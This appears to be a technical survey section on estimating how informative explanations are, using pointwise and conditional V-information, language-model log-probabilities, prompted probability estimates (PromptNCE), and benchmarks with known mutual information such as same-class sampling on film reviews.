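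To check whether there was enough training data, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained BERT on increasingly large random subsets of SNLI. On average, 80 percent of the data gave the same estimate as all of it. This plateau suggests that more data wouldn't help, though it can't rule out that a much larger dataset would. If the estimate is still rising with all the data used, it is probably too low.

The random seed and the stopping point affect the PVI of a single case more than the average over cases. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the PVIs of SNLI cases from BERT models trained with different seeds had correlations above 0.85. Between the first and tenth passes through the training data, the correlation was 0.76. For CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, correlations between different models were only 0.40 to 0.65, probably because it contained less information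 that these models could use. Explanations that reveal little about the label are likely to give correlations closer to CoLA's, so their PVIs should be averaged over several seeds before they are ranked. Adding a constant to every PVI doesn't change the correlation, so a high correlation doesn't show that two runs agree on the average.

### What PVI has shown

Ethayarajh and colleagues designed PVI to measure how difficult a case is for a model, and tested it with BERT on SNLI, MultiNLI (a similar collection with more varied texts) and CoLA. Average PVI was respectively 3.03, 2.87 and 2.45 bits higher for cases that BERT got right than for those it got wrong. It was also higher for cases where more human annotators agreed with the official label.

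They report that predictions start to go wrong at a PVI of about 0.5 bits in all three datasets, and take this as evidence that PVI can be used to compare datasets. For the two datasets with three labels, this result mostly follows from arithmetic. The model always predicts a label with a probability above 1/2 and never predicts one with a probability below 1/3. If the labels are equally common, these probabilities correspond to PVIs of 0.58 and 0 bits, so the change from correct to incorrect predictions must happen between those values.

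Several of the examples with the lowest PVI are mislabelled. One SNLI pair, with a PVI of −7.9 bits, is labelled entailment even though the premise describes a woman laughing and the hypothesis is "The woman is not laughing". Anyone who uses PVI to find bad explanations should therefore check the labels of the lowest-scoring cases first.

Ethayarajh and colleagues then gave BERT only part of the information in each SNLI pair, training a new predictor for each kind of partial input. The table shows the average PVI in bits. The maximum average for three equally common labels is 1.58 bits.

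| What BERT received | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sentences | 1.19 | 1.06 | 1.31 |
| The same words in random order | 1.13 | 0.98 | 1.22 |
| The hypothesis only | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| The premise only | 0.03 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Only words that occur in both sentences | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |

The hypothesis alone provides almost half the usable information, even though judging whether it follows from the premise requires knowing the premise. This is because the people who wrote the hypotheses left hints in their choice of words. An explanation of the same data that merely repeated the hypothesis would therefore score about 0.57 bits, or 0.40 nats, for informativeness without explaining anything.

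PVI also depends on the dataset a case comes from. "That was great!" may have a different PVI among restaurant reviews than among film reviews, because the predictors are trained on different examples. For the same reason, the average PVI of a subset isn't the subset's V-information. If the subset contained only contradictions, predictors trained on it could predict the label without any evidence, so its V-information would be zero. The subset's average PVI under predictors trained on all the labels is more useful.

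Comparing two kinds of evidence for the same case is riskier. Each predictor minimises the average loss over its own dataset, and may do unusually well or badly on a particular case. Ethayarajh and colleagues found an SNLI pair whose PVI was higher after they shuffled its words. A human and a machine explanation of the same case could be misranked in the same way if a separate predictor scores each. Training a single predictor on both kinds of explanation removes this source of error, but the scores then depend on how the two kinds are mixed in the training data.

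PVI can also track changes over time. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, studied over six million product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace. They had a language model select products and measured how much usable information the listings contained about its selections. They trained separate null and evidence predictors for listings from before and after the release of ChatGPT. The later listings contained 0.143 bits more, over 40 percent of the largest possible increase.

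Such a comparison assumes that training came equally close to the best predictor in both periods. Frey and Ethayarajh acknowledge that nothing guarantees this for large language models. They found the increase with several model families but not in a comparison set of regulated texts, so it is less likely to be an artefact of training. Comparisons between sets of explanations need similar controls.

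### Conditional V-information

To measure what an explanation adds to the input, one gives the input to both predictors. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) extended the theory to this case in *Conditional probing*. In the notation used here, their quantity is

I_V(E→Y|X) = H_V(Y|X) − H_V(Y|X,E).

One predictor receives the input and the explanation, and the other receives the input and a placeholder. Hewitt and colleagues worked with vectors and used zeros as the placeholder, but any constant would work. With text, one can leave the explanation out.

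Conditional V-information measures what an explanation adds to the input, so the explanation doesn't have to repeat what the input already provides. Scoring the two separately and subtracting penalises the explanation for everything it leaves out. Suppose an explanation settles only the rare cases where the input is hard to interpret. On its own it reveals less about the label than the input does, so the difference is negative, although the explanation supplies exactly what was missing. The conditional version gives it credit for those cases.

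Hewitt and colleagues compared the two approaches on ELMo, a language model with an input layer and two later layers. They measured how much each later layer reveals about a word's part of speech beyond what the input layer reveals. Subtraction gave 0.20 bits for the first later layer and 0.16 for the second, while the conditional version gave 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent loss between the two layers was therefore information that the input layer already had.

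Ethayarajh and colleagues applied conditional V-information to posts labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. The posts had 0.724 bits of V-information about the label for BERT. Fifty offensive words alone had 0.490 bits, which fell only to 0.482 after conditioning on whether the post's sentiment was positive, neutral or negative. So almost all the information these words gave BERT about the label was separate from sentiment. *When Does Text Inform?* (2026) uses the same idea to test whether text improves forecasts of a time series. It measures the increase in R² when a linear model receives text embeddings as well as past values, and notes that the result depends on the embedding.

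Conditional V-information can be positive even when the explanation comes from the input alone, in which case I(Y;E|X) is always zero. In the prime number example, it is 0.68 nats. A positive value doesn't show that the explainer knew anything beyond the input, because the explainer may only have done some work that the predictor couldn't do. The explanation may also have simply stated the answer, a problem that REV tries to address by comparing explanations with a baseline that adds nothing new.

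Errors in the baseline are harder to avoid here because the baseline predictor has to learn the task from the input, which takes more than counting labels. If its loss is 0.35 nats when the best predictor in the family could reach 0.30, the error adds 0.05 nats to the estimate for every explanation. The baseline predictor therefore needs at least as much tuning as the predictor that receives the explanation.

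### How strong the predictor should be

Pimentel and colleagues argued in 2020 for always using the strongest predictor available, because it gives the tightest lower bound on MI. Their work concerned probes for grammar, but the argument applies equally to explanations. They held that, in terms of MI, learning the task is no different from finding what the vectors contain. They were responding to the many researchers who preferred simple probes for fear that a powerful one would learn the task instead. For each estimate, they trained 50 networks and kept the one with the lowest validation loss.

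Hewitt and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same mathematics. If every sentence had its own arbitrary serial number, those numbers would have the same MI with any grammatical property as BERT's vectors. They argue that probing can't be meant to measure MI, since the vectors are obviously more useful. They treat the choice of family as a hypothesis about how the information is encoded, for example that a linear function can extract it. They deliberately don't say which family is correct, only that the reasons for choosing one should come from outside the theory.

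Pimentel and Cotterell agree that MI with unlimited data is the wrong quantity to measure, but find it arbitrary to restrict the predictor to, say, linear functions. They restrict the amount of training data instead, and plot how fast the information rises as the number of training examples grows. In English, parts of speech were easier to learn from the vectors of ALBERT, a relative of BERT, than from those of BERT or RoBERTa. In a harder grammatical task with little data, the measured information was negative for all three models' vectors but positive for the simpler FastText vectors. As the data grow without limit, the curve approaches the V-information of the predictor's family, so the result still depends on the choice of family.

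More recently, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) argued in *Internal Planning in Language Models* that trained predictors are the wrong tool, because the predictor adds abilities of its own, and its loss depends on the target's complexity and can violate the data processing inequality. V-information partly answers the point about complexity, because it measures how much the evidence reduces the loss. Xu and colleagues intended V-information to allow violations of the inequality. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues propose using a trained network to compress a model's internal states into a small set of codes, then computing MI by counting the codes. But the result depends on the compression, and they use the values only for comparisons within one setting.

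When evaluating explanations, the choice of model family depends on the claim the score should support. To show that explanations contain at least a certain amount of information about the answer, one should use the strongest predictor one can train on the data, together with counted label frequencies. To show that a particular kind of reader could use the explanations, one should choose a family that resembles that reader and fix it before seeing any scores. Otherwise, one could easily try several families and report the one that favours a preferred explainer.

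Even with a well-chosen family, V-information measures only what the family's best member could do after training. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) gives an example of two systems that both receive a signal that determines the right answer. Both have one bit of V-information for the same family, but one always answers correctly and the other is wrong half the time. An explanation with high V-information may likewise not help its actual readers, who haven't trained on thousands of labelled examples.

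## Estimating information from a language model's own probabilities

A trained language model assigns a probability to any text, with or without a context before it, so it can estimate MI without a critic or further training. Let x be the context and y the text that follows, for example an input and its explanation. One adds up the log-probabilities of y's tokens (the words or word pieces that the model predicts one at a time) after x, does the same for y alone, and subtracts:

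log q(y|x) − log q(y),

where q is the model's probability. The result estimates the PMI of the pair, and its average over many pairs estimates the MI. This is the difference-of-entropies estimator with one ready-made model in both roles.

### How the two errors combine

Each of the two average losses exceeds the corresponding true entropy by the KL divergence from the true distribution of texts to the model's. The estimate is too high if this excess is larger without the context, and too low if it is larger with the context. If some explanations have an entropy of 30 nats, or 22 nats once the input is known, their true mutual information with the input is 8 nats.

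| | True entropy | Loss of model A | Loss of model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation alone | 30 | 37 | 31 |
| Explanation after its input | 22 | 24 | 26 |
| Difference | 8 | 13 | 5 |

Model A was trained on few explanations like these, so any hint about their topic and style improves its predictions a lot. Model B already predicts the style well but makes poor use of the input. Given the input, Model A predicts the explanations better than Model B does, but its MI estimate is further from the true value.

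### Text from the model and text from people

If a language model wrote the texts, its own probabilities are the true conditional probabilities, provided that the scoring uses the same prompt and sampling settings. He, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, used this to measure how much a model's summaries reveal about the documents they condense. The probability of a summary without its document is the average of its probability over all documents, and they approximated it with the N documents they had:

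average of [log p(y|x) − log((1/N) Σ p(y|x′))],

where x′ runs over all N documents, including the right one.

This estimator is InfoNCE with the model's probability as the critic, so it cannot exceed ln N and on average underestimates the MI, although He and colleagues call it unbiased. Estimates reached this limit for summaries of clinical reports by the largest models from two families, and for summaries of financial reports by models with only 3 billion parameters. Beyond that limit, the estimator could not measure any further differences between models.

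The InfoNCE bound holds for any fixed critic, so the estimate is still a lower bound on average if another model does the scoring. He et al. mostly used a different model for scoring, because models with 1 to 3 billion parameters sometimes gave high probabilities to nonsense. They also set negative estimates to zero, which hides a sign of error and pushes up values near zero.

For text written by people, both probabilities are approximations, and the entropy of the model's predictions can't be used in place of its loss. Suppose two words are equally likely to come next, but the model gives one of them 0.99 and the other 0.01. The entropy of its prediction is 0.06 nats, its average loss is 2.31, and the true entropy is 0.69. Only the average loss is an upper bound on the true entropy. Human explanations therefore have to be scored by the loss on their actual words, since the probabilities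 of explanations sampled from a model describe that model. Scheibner (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, computed both the loss and the entropy of the predictions and found that in many cases they kept falling as the context grew to about 10,000 characters.

### What "without the context" should mean

MI requires the probability of y averaged over all contexts. Giving the model an empty prompt takes less compute but measures a different quantity. With a chat model, it gives the probability of y as a reply to an empty message.

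In *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) compared the two baselines on 9,691 prompt-response pairs and 26 models. They scored the responses once with an empty prompt and once by averaging each response's probability over ten prompts from other pairs. Across the models, the two sets of MI estimates had a correlation of 0.81 and a rank correlation of 0.69. The empty prompt can therefore be used for a rough comparison of models, but many models change rank, and Oyama and colleagues do not expect the two baselines to give the same MI values.

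If only one prompt in a thousand makes a response likely, ten randomly borrowed prompts will usually miss it, making the average probability far too low and the PMI too high. Leaving out the true context therefore biases the estimate upwards, while including it biases the estimate downwards. With exact conditional probabilities, the two estimates bracket the MI on average, though the gap may be wide. Both versions average the probabilities before taking the logarithm. Averaging the logarithms instead gives CLUB, the upper bound described earlier.

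### Long texts cut in two

In *L2M*, Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025) used the direct method to estimate how the information shared by two halves of a text grows with its length. They took blocks of up to thousands of tokens from old books and Wikipedia and cut each in two. They then used LLaMA 3.1 405B, a large model with public weights, to compute the probability of the second half with and without the first.

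Such models start every text with a beginning-of-text marker. The second half of a block may start mid-sentence, so a model that hasn't seen the first half predicts words that would open a text and assigns too little probability to the actual ones. This inflates the loss measured without the first half, and therefore the MI estimate. Most of the error comes from the first two tokens of the second half. For these, Chen and colleagues used a weighted average of the model's loss (one fifth) and an entropy estimated from counts of token pairs (four fifths). They do not derive these weights, but the correction mattered only for short blocks.

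They checked the result against a CLUB-type estimate, which pairs first halves with second halves from other blocks, so it doesn't require q(y). Both estimates grew roughly as a power of the block length. For blocks split into unequal parts, one pair of fitted curves gives 471 nats for the direct method and 486 for the CLUB-type estimate at 1,000 tokens.

This agreement is good evidence that the start of the text no longer distorts the direct estimate much. It is weaker evidence about the other error, because both methods use the same average of log q(y|x), so a model that misses distant connections lowers both estimates. Chen and colleagues expect the direct estimate to be too high for short blocks and too low for long ones. Consistent with this, a smaller LLaMA model and DeepSeek V3 gave lower values at long lengths.

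Most explanations are only a sentence or two, so an error in the first few tokens makes up a larger part of their score than it would for a longer text. A simple precaution is to put the same short introduction, such as "Explanation:", before y in both terms. This indicates what kind of text follows without adding information about the particular input.

### Shared topic and style

As with InfoNCE, part of the score may reflect only a shared topic or style. Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, tried to remove this part. Their metric, GEM, scores a review by how much it raises the log-probability of another reviewer's review of the same work. GPT-4o first rewrites both reviews in a uniform style. A variant, GEM-S, computes the log-probabilities with and without the first review given the work's abstract, so repeating the abstract does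 not raise a review's score.

For about 180 student reviews of project proposals, the rank correlation with an instructor's grades was 0.30 without rewriting, 0.43 with it, and 0.48 with the abstract as well. GPT-4o's direct ratings of the reviews did slightly better (0.54) but were easier to manipulate. When the researchers replaced human reviews of conference papers with reviews written from the abstract alone, GPT-4o's ratings rose by 0.72 standard deviations, while GEM-S scores fell by 0.57.

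The same changes would suit explanations, with the topic or the label in place of the abstract. However, they change the quantity being estimated, because rewriting each text separately can reduce but not increase the information the two share. Scores from before and after rewriting are therefore not comparable.

### PromptNCE: asking for the probabilities

Many commercial models generate text but don't report the probability of a given text. One can still ask such a model to state a probability in its answer. *PromptNCE* (Woodrow and Piech, 2026) tested how well this works on three datasets where people's responses provide the true PMI.

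| Dataset | Example pair | p(y given x) | p(y) | PMI (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | "shove", answered with "push" | 0.94 | 0.0005 | 7.54 |
| ChaosNLI | "a boy walks through the water" and "A boy walks on water", labelled contradiction | 0.92 | 0.199 | 1.53 |
| GoEmotions | "That game hurt.", labelled sadness | 0.40 | 0.033 | 2.51 |

In Words, participants saw a cue word and gave the first word that came to mind, which produced 10,469 different responses. In ChaosNLI, 100 annotators labelled each pair of sentences from SNLI. In GoEmotions, three to five raters chose from 28 emotions for each Reddit comment. GoEmotions is an unreliable standard for a single pair of comment and emotion because, with five raters, an emotion that a tenth of all people would choose gets a share of either 0 or at least 0.2.

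Woodrow and Piech compared five ways of asking:

- Direct-PMI: the prompt defines PMI and asks for its value.
- Direct-Split: one prompt asks for p(y|x), another for the base rate p(y), and the estimate is the difference of the logarithms.
- InfoNCE: the prompt lists the target among K candidates and asks for a probability for each. The score is the logarithm of the target's probability, with no base rate.
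- MarginalNCE: this is the InfoNCE score minus the logarithm of the base rate.
- PromptNCE: this is MarginalNCE with an additional option, OTHER, in the list.

For Words, the PromptNCE prompt contains a description of the experiment, the cue, a few candidate responses, and a note that the list is incomplete. The model must assign probabilities to every candidate and to OTHER that add up to 1. Suppose 2 percent of people respond with the target and 0.1 percent in total respond with one of the other candidates. On a closed list, the target's share is 0.02/0.021, or 95 percent, which would make its PMI 3.9 nats too high. With OTHER available, the correct probability for the target is 2 percent.

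The method called InfoNCE here differs from the standard InfoNCE estimator, which trains a critic to learn the density ratio. This method instead prompts a model to predict how people would respond, so the answer still needs a base rate. The base-rate prompt contains four example pairs and a few label names, without their frequencies. For Words, it also gives typical ranges, such as 0.00001 to 0.0001 for most responses, which is a considerable hint to the model.

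The table gives rank correlations with the human values for 500 pairs per dataset. The model is Claude Sonnet 4 (2025), and each list has five candidates (three for ChaosNLI).

| Method | Words, p(y given x) | Words, PMI | GoEmotions, p(y given x) | GoEmotions, PMI | ChaosNLI, p(y given x) | ChaosNLI, PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-PMI | – | 0.48 | – | 0.34 | – | 0.72 |
| Direct-Split | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
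| InfoNCE | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| MarginalNCE | 0.21 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| PromptNCE | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| True base rates only | – | 0.86 | – | 0.77 | – | −0.03 |

PromptNCE was the best method for p(y|x), or tied for best, on all three datasets. Its lead was largest on Words, where the candidates cover a tiny fraction of the possible responses, and disappeared on ChaosNLI, where they cover all of them. Token probabilities from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model came close to PromptNCE on Words (0.43) and GoEmotions (0.26) but not on ChaosNLI (0.55). An 8-billion-parameter version was much worse, with 0.15 on ChaosNLI.

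For PMI, the three methods that subtract a base rate did about equally well on Words and GoEmotions, probably because PMI in these datasets varies mostly with how rare the response is. Ranking the pairs only by the true rarity of their responses (last row of the table) beats every prompting method. A correlation of 0.70 on Words therefore shows mainly that the model can estimate which responses are common.

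Woodrow and Piech also combined the model's p(y|x) with the true base rates, which raised PromptNCE from 0.70 to 0.88 on Words and from 0.57 to 0.65 on GoEmotions. The GoEmotions result is still below the 0.77 for base rates alone, so the model's estimates from the comments apparently made the ranking worse. ChaosNLI is the only one of the three datasets where a high correlation shows that the model captured the relation between x and y, and it is also the closest to the task of predicting a label from an explanation.

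### Rankings and values

MI is an average of PMI values, so the size of the estimates matters, but a rank correlation ignores it. Woodrow and Piech checked the scale of the conditional estimates with a calibration slope, which should be 1. With Claude and longer lists, PromptNCE's slope was 0.92 on ChaosNLI, 0.78 on Words and 1.63 on GoEmotions. Direct-Split's slopes were between 0.32 and 0.48. Even with a slope of 1, every estimate could be too high by the same amount.

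Some individual PMI estimates must be far off, because the researchers replaced the model's probability with one in a million whenever it was exactly 0. If the true probability was 0.001, that pair's PMI is 6.9 nats too low. The benchmark did not test averages over a dataset, so the results support using MarginalNCE or PromptNCE to rank pairs, but not to report MI in nats.

Asking the model the same question repeatedly does not help much. Woodrow and Piech put the Direct-Split question for p(y|x) to GPT-5.2 ten times for each of 50 word pairs. The rankings from different runs had an average correlation of 0.86 with each other but only 0.43 with the human data. Averaging all ten runs raised the correlation with the human data only to 0.44, so the error is mostly bias. Adding three or eight worked examples to the prompt did not consistently help either.

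On GoEmotions, correcting the scale of the estimates with 200 pairs whose PMI was known raised PromptNCE's correlation from 0.47 to 0.67, in a version with longer candidate lists and a simpler base-rate prompt. Such pairs are rarely available for explanations. Increasing the number of candidates from 5 to 20 lowered the correlation on GoEmotions from 0.56 to 0.47.

Woodrow and Piech then tried the method on free text for which the true PMI was unknown. A teacher had summarized what each of 100 programming students understood, based on four versions of the student's code. Using PromptNCE, the teacher's summary scored higher than a generic one as context for the student's code in 88 percent of comparisons. Using the closed list, it scored higher in 81 percent. For code the student wrote later, the figures were 74 percent with PromptNCE and 65 percent with the closed list.

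GEM with the 8-billion-parameter model preferred the teacher's summary in only 27 and 18 percent of comparisons, far below chance. The base rate of the code cannot explain this, because it is the same for both summaries and cancels out. The model evidently gave the code a higher probability after the generic summary. Woodrow and Piech present this easy comparison as a proof of concept, but it still shows that a likelihood difference can rank texts in the wrong order.

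### Faults in practice

Log-probabilities add up over tokens, and so do their errors. If the model's loss without the context is 0.05 nats too high per token, the information estimate is 0.5 nats too high for a 10-token explanation and 2 nats too high for a 40-token one. Dividing by the number of tokens gives the information per token, which favors short explanations. He et al. report that a 7-billion-parameter model conveyed 5.5 times as much information per token as a smaller model in the same family, but its summaries were 4.6 times shorter, so the total was only about 1.2 times as high. Reporting the total and the length separately is safer.

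Values per token also depend on the tokeniser, since a word may be one token in one model and three in another. Tokenisation can also cause an error at the boundary between x and y. Many tokenisers join a space to the word after it, so the first word of y can be a different token after a context than at the start of a text. Both terms should be computed on the same sequence of tokens for y.

Memorised text can distort the estimate in either direction. If the model has memorised y alone, it can predict the rest of y from the first few words, so the context x seems to add little. If it has memorised x and y together, x seems to supply almost all the information in y. Public datasets such as SNLI are likely to be in the training data of many models, and Woodrow and Piech could not rule this out for their benchmark.

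Oyama and colleagues show how much training on a dataset can change the estimate. The average of log q(y|x) − log q(y) on a sample of instruction data was 78.2 for one small model and 112.4 for a version trained on that data. For another pair of models and another dataset, it rose only from 46.9 to 47.3. Both models in each pair were scored on the same texts, so the true MI was the same. Part of such a rise may be a real improvement in the model's predictions, but we can't tell how much from the score alone.

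Instruction tuning, which turns a raw language model into an assistant, changes the model's probabilities so that it predicts what an assistant should write, which may differ from what people write. Chen and colleagues therefore used models without this training. Woodrow and Piech cite earlier work in which models tuned on human feedback gave probabilities in words that were better calibrated than their token probabilities. Tuning causes no error when the model's own explanations are being studied, because the tuned distribution is the one to measure.

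If a model doesn't expose its probabilities, an open model can score the texts it produces, but the result depends on how well the open model predicts those texts. For a question with three possible labels, one can also estimate the probabilities by sampling the model's answer many times and counting how often each label appears. This doesn't work for whole explanations, because the model rarely produces the same one twice.

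## Tests on text whose mutual information is known

An estimator's bias can be seen only when the true MI is known. Nobody knows it for real explanations, so researchers build data whose MI follows from the construction and compare the estimates with it. The data range from vectors of random numbers to real film reviews. So far, the tests closer to real text have used simpler relations between the two sides of a pair.

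### Correlated Gaussians

The standard test uses two vectors of d normally distributed numbers. Each number in one vector has correlation ρ with its counterpart in the other and is independent of everything else. The d pairs of numbers are independent, so their information adds up:

I = −(d/2) ln(1 − ρ²).

With ten numbers per vector, a correlation of 0.49 gives a mutual information of 1.39 nats (2 bits), and a correlation of 0.87 gives 6.93 nats (10 bits). The tester can choose any value and draw as many pairs as needed. Zhu and Rudzicz also used this kind of data, with 1,024 numbers per vector.

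The test's weakness is that the MI depends only on the correlations, so someone who suspected this could measure them and put them into the formula. Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues (2023) found in *Beyond Normal* that canonical correlation analysis, which does roughly this, beat all the neural estimators on normal data. That method detects only linear relations, so we can infer little about text from this result.

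### Reversible transforms

A tester can make MI harder to estimate, without changing its true value, by applying a reversible map to each vector. Czyż and colleagues prove that MI also stays the same under continuous reversible maps that add dimensions, such as one that rolls a line up into a spiral. They built forty tasks, with up to 25 numbers per vector and true values of up to 2 nats, and ran nine estimators on 10,000 pairs from each task.

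Most estimates for single numbers and for plain normal vectors were reliable. But when only two numbers in each vector were related and the rest were noise, the nearest-neighbour estimator KSG returned about 70 percent of the true MI with 5 numbers per vector and 10 percent with 25. The neural estimators stayed stable. All the estimators had difficulty with Student distributions, in which two vectors can be uncorrelated and still share information through their extreme values. Estimates also changed under transforms that leave the MI unchanged, so embeddings from two models could contain the same information about a text and still get different scores.

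Foresti and colleagues tested the diffusion estimator MINDE on data with 64 numbers per vector and a true MI of 128 nats. It estimated about 100 nats when the data were normally distributed, but only 50 after they reshaped each number to be uniformly distributed, a reversible step that leaves the true MI unchanged.

They also point out that the whole approach is limited because a reversible transform of each variable preserves the PMI of every pair. A transformed Gaussian therefore still has a Gaussian's pattern of dependence, however strange the data look.

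The same method can produce images. Chen and colleagues, who introduced the vector copula estimator, used an existing set of small pictures of rectangles and blurred spots, generated from a few correlated hidden numbers. They compressed each picture to 16 numbers and used 10,000 pairs. For a true MI of 7, the vector copula estimated 6.53 on the spots and 5.02 on the rectangles. MINE estimated 5.46 and 5.39, and InfoNCE 3.83 and 3.86. InfoNCE's ceiling with batches of 512 is 6.24 nats, which doesn't explain most of its shortfall.

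### Same-class sampling

*A Benchmark Suite for Evaluating Neural Mutual Information Estimators on Unstructured Datasets* (Lee and Rhee, 2024) uses real texts. Its method, same-class sampling, needs a collection of labelled texts, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. Here, A and B are the two texts in a pair, and C is the label.

1. Draw a label C, with all labels equally likely.
2. Draw A at random from the texts with that label.
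3. Draw B at random from the same texts, independently of A.

A and B then share only the label. For example, a positive review of a western may be paired with a positive review of a cartoon. If the label can be read from every text without error, the MI between A and B equals the label entropy H(C).

- The MI is at most H(C). B depends on A only through C, so by the data processing inequality I(A;B) ≤ I(A;C), and I(A;C) cannot exceed H(C).
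- The MI is at least H(C). Let f be a function that returns the correct label for every text. Then f(A) and f(B) both equal C. Processing cannot increase MI, so I(A;B) ≥ I(f(A);f(B)) = I(C;C) = H(C).

Two equally common labels give 1 bit of mutual information (MI). To get larger values, Lee and Rhee join several independent pairs. If A consists of ten reviews and B of ten others with the same ten labels in the same order, the MI is 10 bits.

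The condition about reading the label matters a lot. Suppose each review reveals its label only through its verdict, which is wrong 5 percent of the time. The two verdicts in a pair then disagree in 9.5 percent of cases, and the MI is 0.55 bits instead of 1. An estimator that correctly returned 0.55 would seem to have missed almost half the information. Lee and Rhee therefore used embeddings from a BERT model they had fine-tuned on the labels, so that a very simple classifier could read the labels from the embeddings.

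They also offer a way to confirm the true value without a perfect classifier. InfoNCE gives a lower bound on the MI and H(C) is an upper bound, so if the InfoNCE estimate reaches H(C), the MI must equal H(C). This reasoning is sound apart from sampling error and overfitting, but using it to test InfoNCE itself would be circular.

### The binary symmetric channel

Joining reviews gives only whole numbers of bits. To get values in between, Lee and Rhee borrow a standard model of a noisy line, the binary symmetric channel. Before drawing B, they flip its label with probability β. Each label then contributes

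1 − H(β) bits, where H(β) = −β log₂ β − (1 − β) log₂(1 − β).

With β = 0.11, H(β) is 0.50, so a pair of reviews shares 0.50 bits, or 0.35 nats. The shared information falls from one bit at β = 0 to zero at β = 0.5. The earlier table of "not" and contradictions describes the same kind of channel with β = 0.2, which gives 0.28 bits, or the 0.19 nats calculated there. If A and B each consist of ten reviews, flipping each label in B with probability 0.243 reduces the total from 10 bits to 2.

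### Results on film reviews

The texts are film reviews from IMDB. Each side of a pair was ten BERT embeddings joined end to end into a vector of 7,680 numbers. The critic was a small joint network trained on batches of 64 pairs, and the true MI rose from 2 to 10 bits in five stages of 4,000 training steps. The table gives the mean squared errors in squared bits, with two rows each for Gaussian data and for images of handwritten digits. DV is the Donsker–Varadhan bound without MINE's moving average. The number after SMILE is the clipping level τ, and SMILE-∞ does not clip.

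| Data | True MI (bits) | NWJ | DV | MINE | InfoNCE | SMILE-1 | SMILE-5 | SMILE-∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 2 | 0.150 | 0.143 | 0.147 | 0.162 | 0.097 | 0.155 | 0.153 |
| Text | 4 | 0.336 | 0.312 | 0.335 | 0.641 | 0.234 | 0.301 | 0.328 |
| Text | 6 | 0.668 | 0.596 | 0.625 | 2.390 | 0.305 | 0.328 | 0.606 |
| Text | 8 | 1.309 | 1.092 | 1.108 | 7.288 | 0.297 | 0.274 | 1.159 |
| Text | 10 | 2.659 | 2.345 | 2.027 | 17.757 | 0.319 | 0.749 | 2.476 |
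| Gaussian | 2 | 0.142 | 0.117 | 0.116 | 0.121 | 0.139 | 0.115 | 0.117 |
| Gaussian | 10 | 8.889 | 10 million | 1.973 | 18.400 | 1.443 | 1.658 | 1.262 |
| Images | 2 | 0.288 | 0.175 | 0.217 | 0.179 | 0.142 | 0.191 | 0.189 |
| Images | 10 | 1.580 | 9.529 | 3.249 | 16.742 | 4.197 | 8.987 | 4.899 |

Almost all of InfoNCE's squared error of 17.757 at 10 bits comes from the batch size. With 64 candidates, the estimate cannot exceed log₂ 64 = 6 bits, and an estimator that always returned 6 bits would have a squared error of (10 − 6)² = 16. A perfect critic would average 5.94 bits, which raises the unavoidable error at this batch size to 16.5, so the trained critic was nearly as good as it could be. With 1,024 candidates, a perfect critic would average 9.17 bits and its squared error would drop to about 0.7.

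SMILE-1 has the lowest error on text at 10 bits, but this is probably luck. At 10 bits, the density ratio is 1,024 if all ten labels agree and 0 otherwise. Clipping at τ = 1 raises the zeros to 0.37, so with a perfect critic SMILE-1 would return 11.4 bits and have a squared error of about 2.1. The measured error is only 0.319, so the critic must have scored the true pairs too low, which happened to offset most of the clipping error. SMILE-∞, which uses the same training but no clipping, had a typical error of 1.6 bits, which fits this explanation. On images the two errors evidently didn't cancel, and SMILE-1 did worse than NWJ and MINE.

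Clipping can also make the estimate too low. In another test, Lee and Rhee paired single images that shared one label, so the true MI was 1 bit. The same arithmetic gives 0.76 bits for SMILE-1 with a perfect critic, and they measured 0.75. An estimator whose bias changes sign with the data can score best on one benchmark and still be unreliable on other data.

That test also reveals a fault in an estimator that the suite calls JS, which returned 0.46 bits. JS trains a critic to estimate the log density ratio, then puts that estimate into the NWJ formula, which requires the log ratio plus 1. With a perfect critic, omitting the 1 lowers the result to 0.47 bits.

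Lee and Rhee were surprised that the DV bound stayed stable on text, given Song and Ermon's proof that its variance grows exponentially with MI. Their result is consistent with the proof, which gives only a minimum for the variance of the density ratio. The variance equals that minimum only if every true pair has the same PMI. The reviews at 10 bits meet this condition, so their variance is 1,023, the lowest possible for that MI, compared with about a million for ten correlated Gaussian numbers with the same MI. In a batch of 64, about four of the 4,032 mismatched pairs agree on all ten labels by chance, which is enough for a rough average.

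At 2 bits, the low end of the range, the best estimator's typical error was 0.31 bits, or 0.22 nats. That would be far too large for measuring informativeness, which may be only a few hundredths of a nat. However, the figure overstates the error of a finished estimate, because it averages the errors of individual batches and includes steps when the critic was still learning.

### Critics and shared factors

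The bilinear critic, the kind that Zhu and Rudzicz used for relevance, was stable but biased on Gaussian data and clearly inaccurate on text and images. Joint critics gave reliable estimates on all three kinds of data, and separable critics worked well on text and images. The size of the vectors may explain part of the bilinear critic's failure. A bilinear critic has 59 million weights for two vectors of 7,680 numbers, compared with about a million for two vectors of 1,024. Even so, the result is a good reason to repeat any bilinear estimate with a separable critic.

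Lee and Rhee varied the critic's depth from one to five layers and found practically no correlation between depth and accuracy. When the true mutual information was 2 bits, the squared error of SMILE-∞ on text stayed between 0.150 and 0.173. But the critic needs very little depth to read ten positive-or-negative labels from vectors trained to make them explicit. A critic that has to recognise a contradiction between two sentences might benefit from more layers.

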